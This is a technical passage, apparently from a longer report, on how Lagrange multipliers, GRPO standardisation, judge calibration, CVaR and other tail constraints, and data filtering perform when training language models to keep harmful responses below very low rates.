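A smaller η reduces v but slows the correction of errors. Removing about 63% of an error in λ takes 1/(2v²ε) responses, where ε is the limit, regardless of batch size. Keeping v at 10% therefore requires 500 responses for a limit of 10% and 50,000 for a limit of 0.1%. A real model adapts more slowly than this calculation assumes, so it would need more responses.

Averaging the measured rate over recent batches makes λ change more smoothly but adds no information. λ already sums all the errors, so a moving average only spreads the effect of each violation over later updates. Rescaling the error doesn't help either. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of a language model's responses and divides the measured length by the limit before subtracting 1. With a violation limit of 0.001, the same rescaling would be equivalent to making η a thousand times larger. Length is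 much easier to control because every response has one. If the standard deviation of length equals its mean, the standard error over 64 responses is about 12% of the mean, while for a violation rate of 0.001 it is about four times the rate.

### Delay, overshoot and proportional control

A multiplier can also overshoot because the policy model responds to it with a delay. λ keeps growing while the violation rate is above the limit, even after λ is large enough to eventually bring the rate down. Once the rate falls below the limit, λ declines, and the model may drift back over the limit before λ recovers, starting the cycle again.

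At a very low limit, the model can instead stay in the cautious half of the cycle for a long time. If the limit is 0.1%, λ can fall by at most 0.001η per update, because the violation rate cannot go below zero. Ten updates at a violation rate of 20% add 1.99η to λ, and it takes 1,990 updates without a violation to remove that. At a limit of 10%, the same ten updates would add 1.0η, and ten updates without a violation would remove it.

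Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, describe this slow recovery at a limit of 0.001 and borrow a remedy from control engineering. If e is the measured rate minus the limit, and I is the running sum of e, never below zero, they set

λ = K_P · e + K_I · I,

with negative values again replaced by zero. The second term is the ordinary multiplier, which engineers would call integral control. The first is proportional control, which responds to the current excess and disappears with it. It corresponds to a penalty with a fixed coefficient on the squared excess, not to the constant charge per violation in the previous section.

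Proportional control reacts quickly but cannot hold a model exactly at the limit, because λ falls to zero there. To keep λ at 0.42 with an excess of only 0.0001, K_P would have to be about 4,200. One violation in a batch of 64 would then push λ up to about 61. The integral term removes the need for a permanent excess, so K_P can be much smaller.

To prevent overshoot, Peng, Duan and colleagues also stop adding the excess to the running sum when it is above 20 percentage points, and add only 30% of it when it is between 5 and 20 points. They divide each update by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause a very large step.

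One test of the method used a simulated car that follows another car closely and must keep a gap of more than two metres for 40 time steps. The allowed failure probability was 10% in one experiment and 0.1% in another. The combined method met both limits over five runs. Proportional control alone met neither limit with K_P set to 12 or 80. The ordinary multiplier broadly met the limits, but it oscillated at the 10% limit and earned less reward. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, mentions that a much smaller step size for the ordinary multiplier gave terrible results.

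This shows that training can reach a limit of 0.001, but under favourable conditions. Each update used 4,096 simulated drives, enough for about four failures at the limit. The researchers also had equations for the cars' motion, so they could replace the 0/1 failure label with a smooth approximation and calculate how each action affected the risk. Training could therefore also use how close safe drives had come to failing. A method without those equations took at least five times as long to train. A language model's sampled text and a judge's yes-or-no labels don't allow a comparable calculation.

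Many methods cap λ, which limits overshoot. But if training cannot meet the constraint, λ rises to the cap, and the cap then sets the penalty weight. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of heating control, the constraint allowed no discomfort, even though some episodes began with the building outside the comfortable range. In all ten runs, the multiplier reached its cap of 100, which was 50 times the largest fixed weight in the study. Chow and colleagues' algorithm doubles the cap and continues training when the multiplier reaches it, but this helps only if some model can meet the limit.

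A capped multiplier can also fail to keep violations below a limit, even when the limit is achievable. *Learning When to Act* (2026) used a capped multiplier with a 1% limit in simulated control tasks. The best checkpoint of a pendulum controller violated the constraint 8% of the time, and the final checkpoint 43%. For a quadrotor, the figures were 35% and 59%. The last checkpoint may not be the safest, so developers should test earlier ones too.

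### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which weakens a large fixed penalty and can also cancel a multiplier. The clearest case is Safety-GRPO, which Mohri and colleagues derived but did not test. Its reward consists only of penalties, so with one constraint, a response that violates it earns −λ and every other response earns 0. After the division, the scores are the same whether λ is 0.1 or 100.

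Setting the multiplier λ to zero then makes all rewards equal, so nothing discourages violations, while almost any positive value discourages them at full strength. The KL penalty is not part of the standardised reward, so λ cannot control the balance between avoiding violations and staying near the reference model. If there are several constraints, the multipliers still set their relative weights.

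When the reward contains something besides penalties, the division distorts λ without fully cancelling it. Girgis and colleagues show that the effective weight on a standardised penalty is

λ · σ_v / σ_total,

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the violation labels in the group and σ_total is that of the combined reward. Suppose one response in eight is a violation and the main reward is uncorrelated with violations. If the main reward has a standard deviation of 0.01, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 changes the effective weight only from 0.96 to 1.00. If its standard deviation is 1, the same increase changes the effective weight from 0.03 to 0.31. One value of λ can therefore mean strong pressure on one prompt and weak pressure on another. With several constraints, changing one multiplier also changes σ_total, and with it the weight on everything else.

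### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues' solution is to standardise the main reward and each violation label separately before combining them. The score for a response becomes

λ_R · Z_R − λ₁ · Z₁ − λ₂ · Z₂ − …,

where each Z is a standardised value. The weights, including the reward's weight λ_R, always add up to one. A constraint can therefore dominate the update, but its multiplier cannot grow without limit.

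Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this does not exactly restore the original Lagrangian. Relative to its weight under plain labels, a violation counts 1.5 times as much when it is the only one in a group of eight responses as when the group has four violations. The violation rate can still settle at the limit because the software updates the multipliers from the plain violation rate in the batch.

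In the grid-crossing test, the violation rates rose to their 1% limits only with separate standardisation. When the researchers standardised the combined reward instead, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The agent was safer than required and reached its goal less often. Each update used 64 episodes, the same batch size as in the calculation above. If each episode gives one label, a 1% limit allows an average of 0.64 violations per batch, and a 0.1% limit would allow 0.064.

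The driving results favour separate standardisation less clearly. The table shows a score for progress along the route and the violation rates on the real scenes, where the limits were again 1%. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict future rewards.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Leaving the drivable area | Wrong direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
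| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 21.1% | 2.2% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, combined standardisation | 4.5% | 11.3% | 1.3% | 0.868 |
| GRPO, separate standardisation | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 0.796 |
| PPO with multipliers | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.6% | 0.721 |

Each of the 450 real scenes accounts for 0.22 percentage points. The two GRPO versions differ by about one scene on collisions and one on direction, but by about 18 on leaving the drivable area. With combined standardisation, the multiplier for that constraint approached its maximum, but the rate stayed above the limit while progress kept increasing. With separate standardisation, the constraint responded within about 1,000 steps. PPO had fewer collisions than either GRPO version, but its car made less progress.

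The mathematics experiment is closer to enforcing a content policy because the model writes text. Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on school word problems and rewarded short answers. The constraints allowed at most 1% of responses to break the required format and at most 1% to give something other than an integer. They also limited wrong answers to 25%, 10% or 5%, depending on the model's size. All models met their limits on the training questions. The table gives the rates on test questions.

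| Model size (parameters) | Format errors | Non-integer answers | Wrong answers (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4.7% | 3.4% | 28.8% (25%) |
| 3 billion | 1.3% | 0.6% | 19.8% (10%) |
| 7 billion | 1.1% | 0.4% | 11.3% (5%) |

Only two of the nine test rates are within their limits. The two larger models came close to their limits on format, but software can check formatting and integers almost without error, and following the format barely reduces performance on the task. Content policy violations are harder to detect, and avoiding them reduces performance more. A multiplier controls the rate on training prompts, so a developer has to leave a margin below the limit for new prompts.

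Girgis and colleagues warn that an infeasible limit can also stall progress on every other constraint. With weights that add up to one, a constraint that training can never meet takes weight from all the rest. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them during training, but have not tested this.

### Safety as a Budget

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, applied multipliers to harmful answers and over-refusal in Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. The limits allowed harmful help in 10% of responses to harmful prompts and refusals in 10% of responses to harmless ones. Another small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, served as the judge and gave probabilities of harmful help and refusal. The penalties and measured rates used these probabilities instead of 0/1 labels.

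Han's analysis starts from the judge's bias b, defined as its average score minus the true rate. Ignoring noise, λ can stop changing in three situations:

- **Between zero and the cap.** The judge's average equals the limit, so the true rate is ε − b.
- **At zero.** The judge's average is at or below the limit, so the true rate is at most ε − b.
- **At the cap.** The judge's average is at or above the limit, so the true rate is at least ε − b.

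With an unbiased judge, a multiplier that settles between zero and the cap enforces the limit exactly. But the judge, Qwen3.5-4B, gave refusal an average probability of 0.18 on harmless prompts, where the true rate was 0.02. With this bias (b = 0.16), meeting the limit of 0.10 would have required an impossible refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier had climbed to 2.8 when training ended, although the model refused only about 2% of harmless prompts. This needless pressure against refusing worked against the limit on harmful answers.

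Han tested the analysis by taking probabilities p from Jev, a model TypeSafe AI built to answer yes-or-no questions, and distorting them without changing their order. The main reward still used the original scores, so only the penalties and the measured rates changed. The harm rates below are averages over three runs, and the multipliers come from one of those runs.

| Scores used for the limit | Final harm multiplier | Harmful responses on test prompts |
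|---|---|---|
| Inflated (p^0.3) | 10.0 (the cap) | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.4 | 7.5% |
| Corrected | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Deflated (p³) | 0 | 12.2% |

In all three runs, the penalty multiplier λ rose to its cap when the judge's scores were inflated, returned to zero when they were deflated, and settled in between under the other two conditions. A judge that ranks responses well can therefore still make the limit meaningless if its scores are too high or too low.

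Han corrected the scores with a calibration map, a step function that replaces each probability with the observed frequency of the event and never reverses the order of the scores. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, labelled the responses used to fit the map, and about 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the bias to about 0.01. These responses came from throughout a training run without limits, because the judge's bias on harm changed as the model did. Han applied the map only to the penalties and the measured rates. Applying it to the main reward too gave many different responses the same score and made the result worse.

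The next table gives the harm rate on 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs. Before training, the model responded harmfully to 17.1% of the prompts.

| Treatment of rewards | No limit | Uncorrected judge | Calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined standardisation (standard GRPO) | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Separate standardisation | same as standard GRPO | 7.6% | 4.8% |
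| No division by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Calibration alone did not help standard GRPO. The harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but GRPO's division cancelled its effect. With both problems fixed, harmful responses fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points for the improvement. The model refused at most 2% of a larger set of 400 harmless queries, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. Prompting the original model to decline harmful requests, without any training, lowered the rate of harmful responses to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the held-out harmless prompts.

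The 4.8% does not show that the multiplier held the model at its 10% limit, because the limit applied to training prompts and standard GRPO was already below 10% on the test prompts. Han had chosen the training prompts because the original model answered them harmfully only some of the time. In one calibrated run, the harm rate on training prompts was 3.2% over the last 20 of 80 steps, well under the limit, so the multiplier should still have been falling. On HADES, a different set of attacks that hides harmful intent in images, the calibrated model's harm rate was 12.8%, compared with 28.9% for standard GRPO.

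Qwen3.8-Max both labelled the data for the map and judged the test, which could favour calibration. But a map fitted to another model's labels gave a similar result, 6.6% instead of 6.1% without division. One human annotator also checked 200 responses, and the test judge caught 72% of those the annotator labelled harmful. The absolute rates are therefore less certain than the ranking of the methods, which held under the annotator's labels and a second judge.

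Han also compared the multiplier with fixed penalties, using Jev as the judge. In one run with a 10% limit, λ peaked at 2.0 and ended at 1.4, and the harm rate was 7.6%. A fixed λ of 2 gave 8.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 7.6%. A fixed λ of 1.4 gave 12.0%, no better than training with no limit. A developer who reuses a multiplier's final value as a fixed penalty could therefore choose one that is too weak.

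### The same method at a limit of 0.001

Han's training used 80 steps with 32 responses each, or 2,560 responses. At a violation rate of 0.001, the whole run would contain fewer than three violations on average, with an 8% chance of none. If the batches reflected the training set's mix of 120 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the harmful prompts would produce about one violation on average.

With a step size of 0.5, the penalty multiplier λ could fall by at most 0.0005 per step after an overshoot. If the harm rate stayed at its initial 10%, λ would reach 2 in about 40 steps. Bringing it back to zero would then take at least 4,000 steps, 50 times the length of the run.

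The judge's remaining bias of about 1 percentage point is acceptable when the limit is 10%, but it is ten times a limit of 0.1%. At the lower limit, if the judge overestimates the violation rate by 1 point, the multiplier λ rises to its cap because meeting the limit would require an impossible true rate of −0.9%. If the judge underestimates the rate by 1 point, the multiplier permits a true rate of 1.1%. Two hundred labels are too few to measure the bias precisely enough to correct for it, although reviewing flagged responses a second time before each update of λ would remove most of the upward bias.

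Han's test set is also too small to verify such a limit. Even if none of the 1,037 responses were harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.29%.

### The tightest limits in published runs

No published run with a language model appears to have used a multiplier with a limit below 1%. Girgis and colleagues set the tightest limits, for formatting and driving. Han tried limits of 20%, 10% and 5% for harmful responses. With the 5% limit, the measured rate was still about 9% after 80 steps and λ was still rising, but a longer run of 120 steps settled.

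| Experiment | What the constraint limits | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han | Harmful answers from a vision-language model | 5% | About 9% in training after 80 steps |
| Girgis and colleagues | Format errors from a seven-billion-parameter language model | 1% | 1.1% on test questions |
| Girgis and colleagues | Leaving the drivable area, with a driving model | 1% | 7.2% on real test scenes |
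| *Learning When to Act* | Failures of a simulated quadrotor controller | 1% | 59% for the final controller |
| Peng, Duan and colleagues | Driving too close in a car simulation | 0.1% | Met, with 4,096 drives per update |

Giving risky prompts their own multiplier brings part of a 0.1% limit into the range of these experiments, because the limit for those prompts is about 8% in the example traffic, close to Han's 10%. The limit for ordinary prompts is 0.02%, so low that a multiplier would mostly respond to chance. For those prompts, a fixed penalty checked against large samples every few hundred updates is more practical.

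## Constraints on the worst part of the harm-score distribution

A graded harm score distinguishes responses that come close to breaking the content policy from other harmless responses, while a 0/1 label treats them alike. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a response is a violation if it scores at least 0.5. Suppose 0.1% of responses score that high, 1% score at least 0.3 and 5% score at least 0.2. A batch of 512 then has only a 40% chance of containing a violation, but it contains on average about five responses that score at least 0.3 and 26 that score at least 0.2.

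Training against near misses also makes violations rarer if both have the same cause, such as a tendency to give too much detail about poisons. It doesn't help with violations that have other causes, such as a jailbreak that produces either a refusal or a complete harmful answer.

### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

The 99.9% quantile of the harm score, known in finance as the value at risk, is the lowest value that at least 99.9% of responses do not exceed. Keeping this quantile below 0.5 keeps the violation rate at or below 0.001. But the quantile does not measure how harmful the responses above it are.

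Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean harm score of the worst fraction ε of responses. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example from robotics in which 90 of 100 episodes have a score of 0, the other ten have a score of 100, and the limit is 25. The mean score is 10, which is within the limit, but the CVaR for the worst 10% is 100.

CVaR can also be written without sorting the scores:

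CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(s − η, 0)] / ε },

where s is the harm score. The quantile is a value of η that gives the minimum. Training software can therefore learn η as one extra number and estimate the rest as an ordinary average.

A limit on CVaR implies the chance constraint. If more than 0.1% of responses scored at least 0.5, the worst 0.1% would all score at least 0.5, so their mean would be at least 0.5. A CVaR below 0.5 at ε = 0.001 therefore guarantees a violation rate of at most 0.1%.

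A model can keep its violation rate below the limit and still have a CVaR above 0.5. For example, if every violation scores 0.9 and every other response scores 0, CVaR stays below 0.5 only if the violation rate is below 0.056%, little more than half the limit. This extra strictness penalises grave violations more than mild ones, which a developer may want. With 0/1 labels, CVaR adds nothing to the violation rate, because below the limit it equals that rate divided by 0.001.

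### The worst 0.1% of a batch

A batch of 512 responses contains, on average, about 0.5 responses from the worst 0.1% of the harm-score distribution, and only 40% of batches contain any. To average over ten responses from that tail, the software would have to collect about 10,000 responses, or 20 batches, while the policy model kept changing.

A developer could measure a wider tail and set a lower ceiling on its mean. If the tail is the worst fraction a and the violation rate p is at most a, violations contribute at least 0.5p/a to the tail's mean. The table gives the ceiling that guarantees a violation rate of at most 0.001.

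| Tail | Responses in a batch of 512 | Ceiling on the tail's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.1% | 0.5 | just below 0.5 |
| Worst 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| Worst 10% | 51 | 0.005 |
| All responses | 512 | 0.0005 |

The last row is the ceiling on the mean score derived earlier. That ceiling would be impossible to meet if the judge gave cake recipes a score of 0.01. The same recipes would also exceed the ceiling for the worst 10% of responses, but not the one for the worst 1%. Near misses, however, would exceed the 1% ceiling. In the opening example, every response in the worst 1% scores at least 0.3, six times the ceiling, although the violation rate is exactly at the limit.

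CVaR is much easier to use on risky prompts alone. In the example traffic, these prompts may have a violation rate of about 8%. With one response to each of 512 risky prompts, the worst 8% is 41 responses, which is enough for a usable estimate in every update.

### Smooth upper bounds on the violation label

Another approach replaces the 0/1 violation label with a continuous function of the harm score s that is never smaller than the label. If the function's average is at most 0.001, so is the violation rate. Two common choices, for a threshold of 0.5 and a steepness b, are the ramp max(1 + b(s − 0.5), 0) and the exponential exp(b(s − 0.5)).

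| Harm score | 0/1 label | Ramp, b = 2 | Ramp, b = 10 | Exponential, b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.80 | 5 | 2,981 |

A smooth function also penalizes near misses. If the steeper ramp replaces v in the penalty, a response that scores 0.45 receives half the penalty of a borderline violation. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a smooth function to estimate the gradient of the violation rate, because it can do so from 0/1 labels.

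The ramp is closely related to CVaR. It starts to rise at the score η = 0.5 − 1/b. Dividing the constraint on its average by b and rearranging gives

η + E[max(s − η, 0)] / 0.001 ≤ 0.5,

which is the CVaR formula with a fixed η. With the best possible b, limiting the ramp's average to 0.001 is the same as limiting CVaR to 0.5. Any other b makes the constraint stricter.

The exponential is even stricter than the ramp with the same b, because it is never below the ramp. Its constraint is equivalent to a limit on entropic risk, (1/b) · ln E[exp(b · s)], which is close to the mean score when b is small and approaches the highest possible score as b grows. With b = 20, the limit is 0.155.

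The exponential is awkward to use at a limit of 0.001, whatever the value of b. With b = 10, a response scoring 0.01 counts as 0.007, so harmless responses alone would reach seven times the limit. With b = 20, harmless responses add almost nothing, but one response in three million scoring 0.9 would use up the whole limit, even if that score were a false alarm.

### A chance constraint in supervised fine-tuning

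The ramp that Entesari and Fazlyab used in supervised fine-tuning, described earlier, allows the log-probability of at most 5% of stored safe answers to fall by more than 0.1 nats. In effect, it caps the average positive fall at 0.005 nats.

Entesari and Fazlyab enforce this constraint by correcting each update. Let L be the fine-tuning loss and g the average of the ramp minus 0.05, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction −∇L. The method instead takes the closest direction d that satisfies

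∇g · d ≤ −κg,

where κ controls how quickly g may approach zero. If −∇L already satisfies this condition, nothing changes. Otherwise the method uses

d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖².

Here λ is a penalty weight recalculated at every step. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, it does not accumulate past errors, so it cannot stay high for thousands of updates after an overshoot. Because κ is set to the inverse of the learning rate, each step may, to a first approximation, use all the remaining room below the limit and should remove any excess at once.

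This calculation assumes exact values of g and its gradient, but in training they were estimated from batches of ten stored answers. If the tolerated fraction were 0.1%, a batch would contain an answer over the threshold about once in 100 steps. The ramp would still get a signal from smaller falls.

The main experiments trained each model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, for 20 passes. The other half taught a simple task, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The models then answered 700 new harmful prompts, and an answer counted as harmful if a classifier assigned any category of harm a probability above 0.4. The table gives the results for the sentiment task.

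| Model | Before task training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The method largely prevented the increase in harm, but it also limited what two of the three models learned on school mathematics. Qwen-3.5-4B reached 26.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, though the two defences with similar harm rates reached only about 14%. The exception was Qwen-3.5-9B, which reached 32.5% with the constraint and 30.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Each step took about twice as long as an ordinary one. A version with a multiplier was faster but allowed more harmful answers on mathematics (38.0% instead of 30.3%) and slightly more on news classification. On sentiment, the two versions barely differed.

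These results give no evidence that the tolerated fraction controls how often a model gives harmful answers. In the main comparison, the lowest harm rate with the constraint was 34.0%. In a separate series of runs, the harm rate stayed between 30% and 32% as the tolerated fraction rose from 1% to 20%.

The constraint can also fail to preserve a model's existing safety. Entesari and Fazlyab started from a safer version of Qwen-3.5-4B, and constrained training on the sentiment task raised its harm rate from 20.4% to 37.8%. They suggest that the loss on stored answers doesn't fully capture the safer model's behaviour, and note that they had not retuned the settings for that model. A limit on the violation rate would need a constraint on scores of the model's own responses, which they leave to future work.

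### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gradually restricts reinforcement learning to the lowest-reward responses in each batch. Using only these responses from the start would leave the model with few good examples to learn from, so the method begins with a model already fine-tuned on good text and trains on whole batches at first. It then discards more and more of the highest-reward responses until only a chosen fraction of each batch remains.

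Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early model, to continue film reviews positively and hostile comments politely. On the review prompts with the worst starting text, their method raised the average sentiment score from −1.16 under ordinary reinforcement learning to −0.44, although the standard deviations across three runs were large, at 0.37 and 0.51. On the worst comment prompts, it raised the non-toxicity score from 1.69 to 2.06 in one set and from 2.56 to 2.83 in another, with much less variation. The drawback on reviews was a small rise in perplexity, from 44.3 to 47.4, which means the model gave good text a lower probability.

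The tests measured average performance on difficult prompts, not the rate of rare bad responses. The fractions in the published tuning results were also large, between 20% and 40%. With a fraction of 0.1% and a batch of 512 responses, the method's rounding rule would keep only one response.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so a developer can adjust its caution after training. A small network learns the threshold η for each prompt and fraction. The main experiments used the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M and fractions from 10% to 90%.

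The next table compares separately trained models to show the effect of focusing on the tail. Its values are the negative of a learned harm score, so higher is safer.

| Trained on | Mean of the worst 20% of responses | Mean of the worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable fraction | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% of responses made the tail much safer without making the other responses worse. Liu and colleagues caution that harm scores are imperfect proxies for human judgement, although results from a separate language-model judge broadly supported their comparison of methods.

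The method calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so the worst 10% of answers to a question about cooking count as much as the worst 10% of answers to a question about explosives. Limiting the average violation rate would instead require the worst responses across all traffic, and most of those responses come from risky prompts. The gradient also contains the factor 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of responses in the tail. At 10%, each response in the tail is weighted by 10. At 0.1%, the weight would be 1,000, and most batches would contain no responses from the tail.

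Focusing on the tail can also make a model useless. When Tetteh and Fleming applied stricter constraints to a simulated robot navigating among dense hazards, the robot almost stopped doing its task. Even so, the CVaR of the worst 10% stayed above about 130, against a budget of 25. On two running tasks, several methods brought the tail within the budget without losing performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often the robot can act both safely and well. A language model can usually give a helpful and harmless answer to an ordinary prompt, but on many risky prompts the only safe option may be to refuse.

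### Stochastic dominance over a reference model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy model's whole distribution of harm scores with the reference model's. One distribution is safer than another in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if its score is no higher at any quantile. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires a total improvement of at least κ:

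∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

Q(q) is the policy model's score at quantile q, Q_ref(q) is the reference model's, and w(q) is the weight given to that quantile. Equal weights emphasise the mean. Setting w to 10 above the 90% quantile and to 0 elsewhere emphasises the CVaR of the worst 10%.

This constraint is weaker than dominance because it adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile that gets worse. Suppose κ is 10 and the weights are those for the worst 10% of responses. If nine tenths of that tail improved by 12 points, the total would be 10.8, which satisfies the constraint even if the worst 1% of all responses became far more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues therefore state the CVaR guarantee only for the case in which no quantile gets worse, a condition they expect to hold approximately by the end of training.

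To obtain a gradient, RAD treats the integral as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Moving a policy-model score x to a reference score y adds a penalty of max(y − x, 0), and with equal weights the smallest total equals the integral. An entropy term makes the solution vary smoothly with the scores, so the software can calculate how the total depends on each quantile. In the policy update, each response receives a bonus for every quantile at or above its own score, so the number of bonuses ranges from almost none for the most harmful response to all of them for the least harmful.

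The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and preference labels, with κ = 10. Before reinforcement learning, 55% of the model's responses were safe according to the learned harm score used in training. The table shows the share of safe responses afterwards and the results of a comparison with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

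| Method | Safe responses, BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, weights near the 90% quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, linear weights (2q) | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power weights (3q²) | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
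| RAD, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Two of the RAD versions produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes RAD models in general as safer. The version trained on the worst 10% had the highest share of safe responses but lower learned helpfulness scores than Safe RLHF. The versions with power and exponential weights balanced safety and helpfulness better. They matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness and had the clearest advantage on HarmBench.

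RAD does not hold the violation rate below a fixed limit. In this experiment, 45% of the reference model's responses were unsafe by the learned score, so even perfect dominance over that model would guarantee only that the rate is no higher than 45%. With the best version of RAD, 3% of responses were still unsafe, which is 30 times a limit of 0.1%.

The weights also put little emphasis on very rare responses. The worst 0.1% of responses receive 0.3% of the total weight under the power and exponential schemes, and 1% under the scheme for the worst 10%. A developer could concentrate the weight further, but RAD would then have to estimate the 99.9% quantile and, like any other tail method, would have too few samples.

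### Whether the harm score ranks the worst responses correctly

CVaR, smooth bounds and RAD all rely on the most harmful responses getting the highest harm scores. A judge can rank responses well overall and still misrank those at the top. In the earlier example, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 10,890 responses in a million, of which 900 were violations. If its scores did not distinguish real violations from false alarms, about 8% of the 1,000 highest-scoring responses would be violations. A constraint on these responses, the worst 0.1%, would mostly penalize harmless ones.

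Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a machine's harm score may not rise consistently with human ratings. They simulated this with three pairs of toxicity classifiers, with one classifier in each pair standing in for human raters and the other for the machine judge. The most closely matched pair had a rank correlation of 0.78. If scores with that correlation followed a joint normal distribution, the two lists of the worst 10% of responses would share about 56% of their members, but the lists of the worst 0.1% would share only about 26%. Real scores could agree better or worse, depending on how easy the most serious violations are to recognise.

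Direct evidence about real judges is limited. *SHARP* (2026) found moderate agreement between Claude, Gemini and GPT judges when they ranked prompts by severity of harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) scores judges on whether they rate harmful responses above harmless ones, which is easier than ordering the most harmful responses. Pandit and colleagues, who were promoting a rival classifier, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming keywords than to meaning. If so, it would put harmless answers about dangerous subjects near the top of the harm-score distribution.

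Chen and colleagues limit CVaR without assuming that the judge ranks responses accurately. After training, their method samples responses until one scores below a cutoff. It uses responses that people have rated to set the cutoff so that an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the human ratings stays below a target. In tests with the simulated human ratings, the method held the CVaR of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% at or below its targets. The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but the filter rejects more responses, and each answer required more samples as the rank correlation fell.

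The guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample. The experiment used about 6,000 prompts to choose the cutoff, so the worst 0.1% would be only six prompts, too few for the normal approximation behind the bound.

A developer can test a judge's ranking before using it in a tail constraint. In a sample of 100,000 responses, the 0.1% that the judge scores as most harmful is 100 responses, few enough for people to read. They should also read a random sample of lower-scoring responses and check where the judge ranks known violations, because the top 100 won't include violations that the judge scored too low. During training, a stronger judge could rescore the five or ten highest-scoring responses in each batch before the update uses them. People would need to repeat the full check as training changes the policy model.

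## Filtering data and choosing training prompts

Penalties, multipliers and tail constraints change how training scores a response. A developer can also change what the model trains on, and can apply a filter at four points.

| Where the filter acts | What it removes | What the model can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | Text about a dangerous subject, or text that is itself harmful | The same facts from documents the filter missed, from later training or from the prompt |
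| Supervised examples | Demonstrations that break the content policy | Violations that pretraining made possible and reinforcement learning rewards |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | Requests likely to draw a violation, or tasks that exercise a dangerous skill | New habits from other prompts, which may carry over to the missing ones |
| The model's own sampled responses | Responses that the judge flags | Violations that the judge misses |

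Each filter's threshold determines only the make-up of the data. The violation rate also depends on the model, the reward and the length of training, so no threshold corresponds to a rate of 0.001.

### Pretraining documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strong version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the weak version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

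The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology when they rated each possible answer separately, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool can find such passages.

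These tests used multiple-choice questions to measure the knowledge of models without instruction tuning, so they don't measure how often a model violates a policy. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request.

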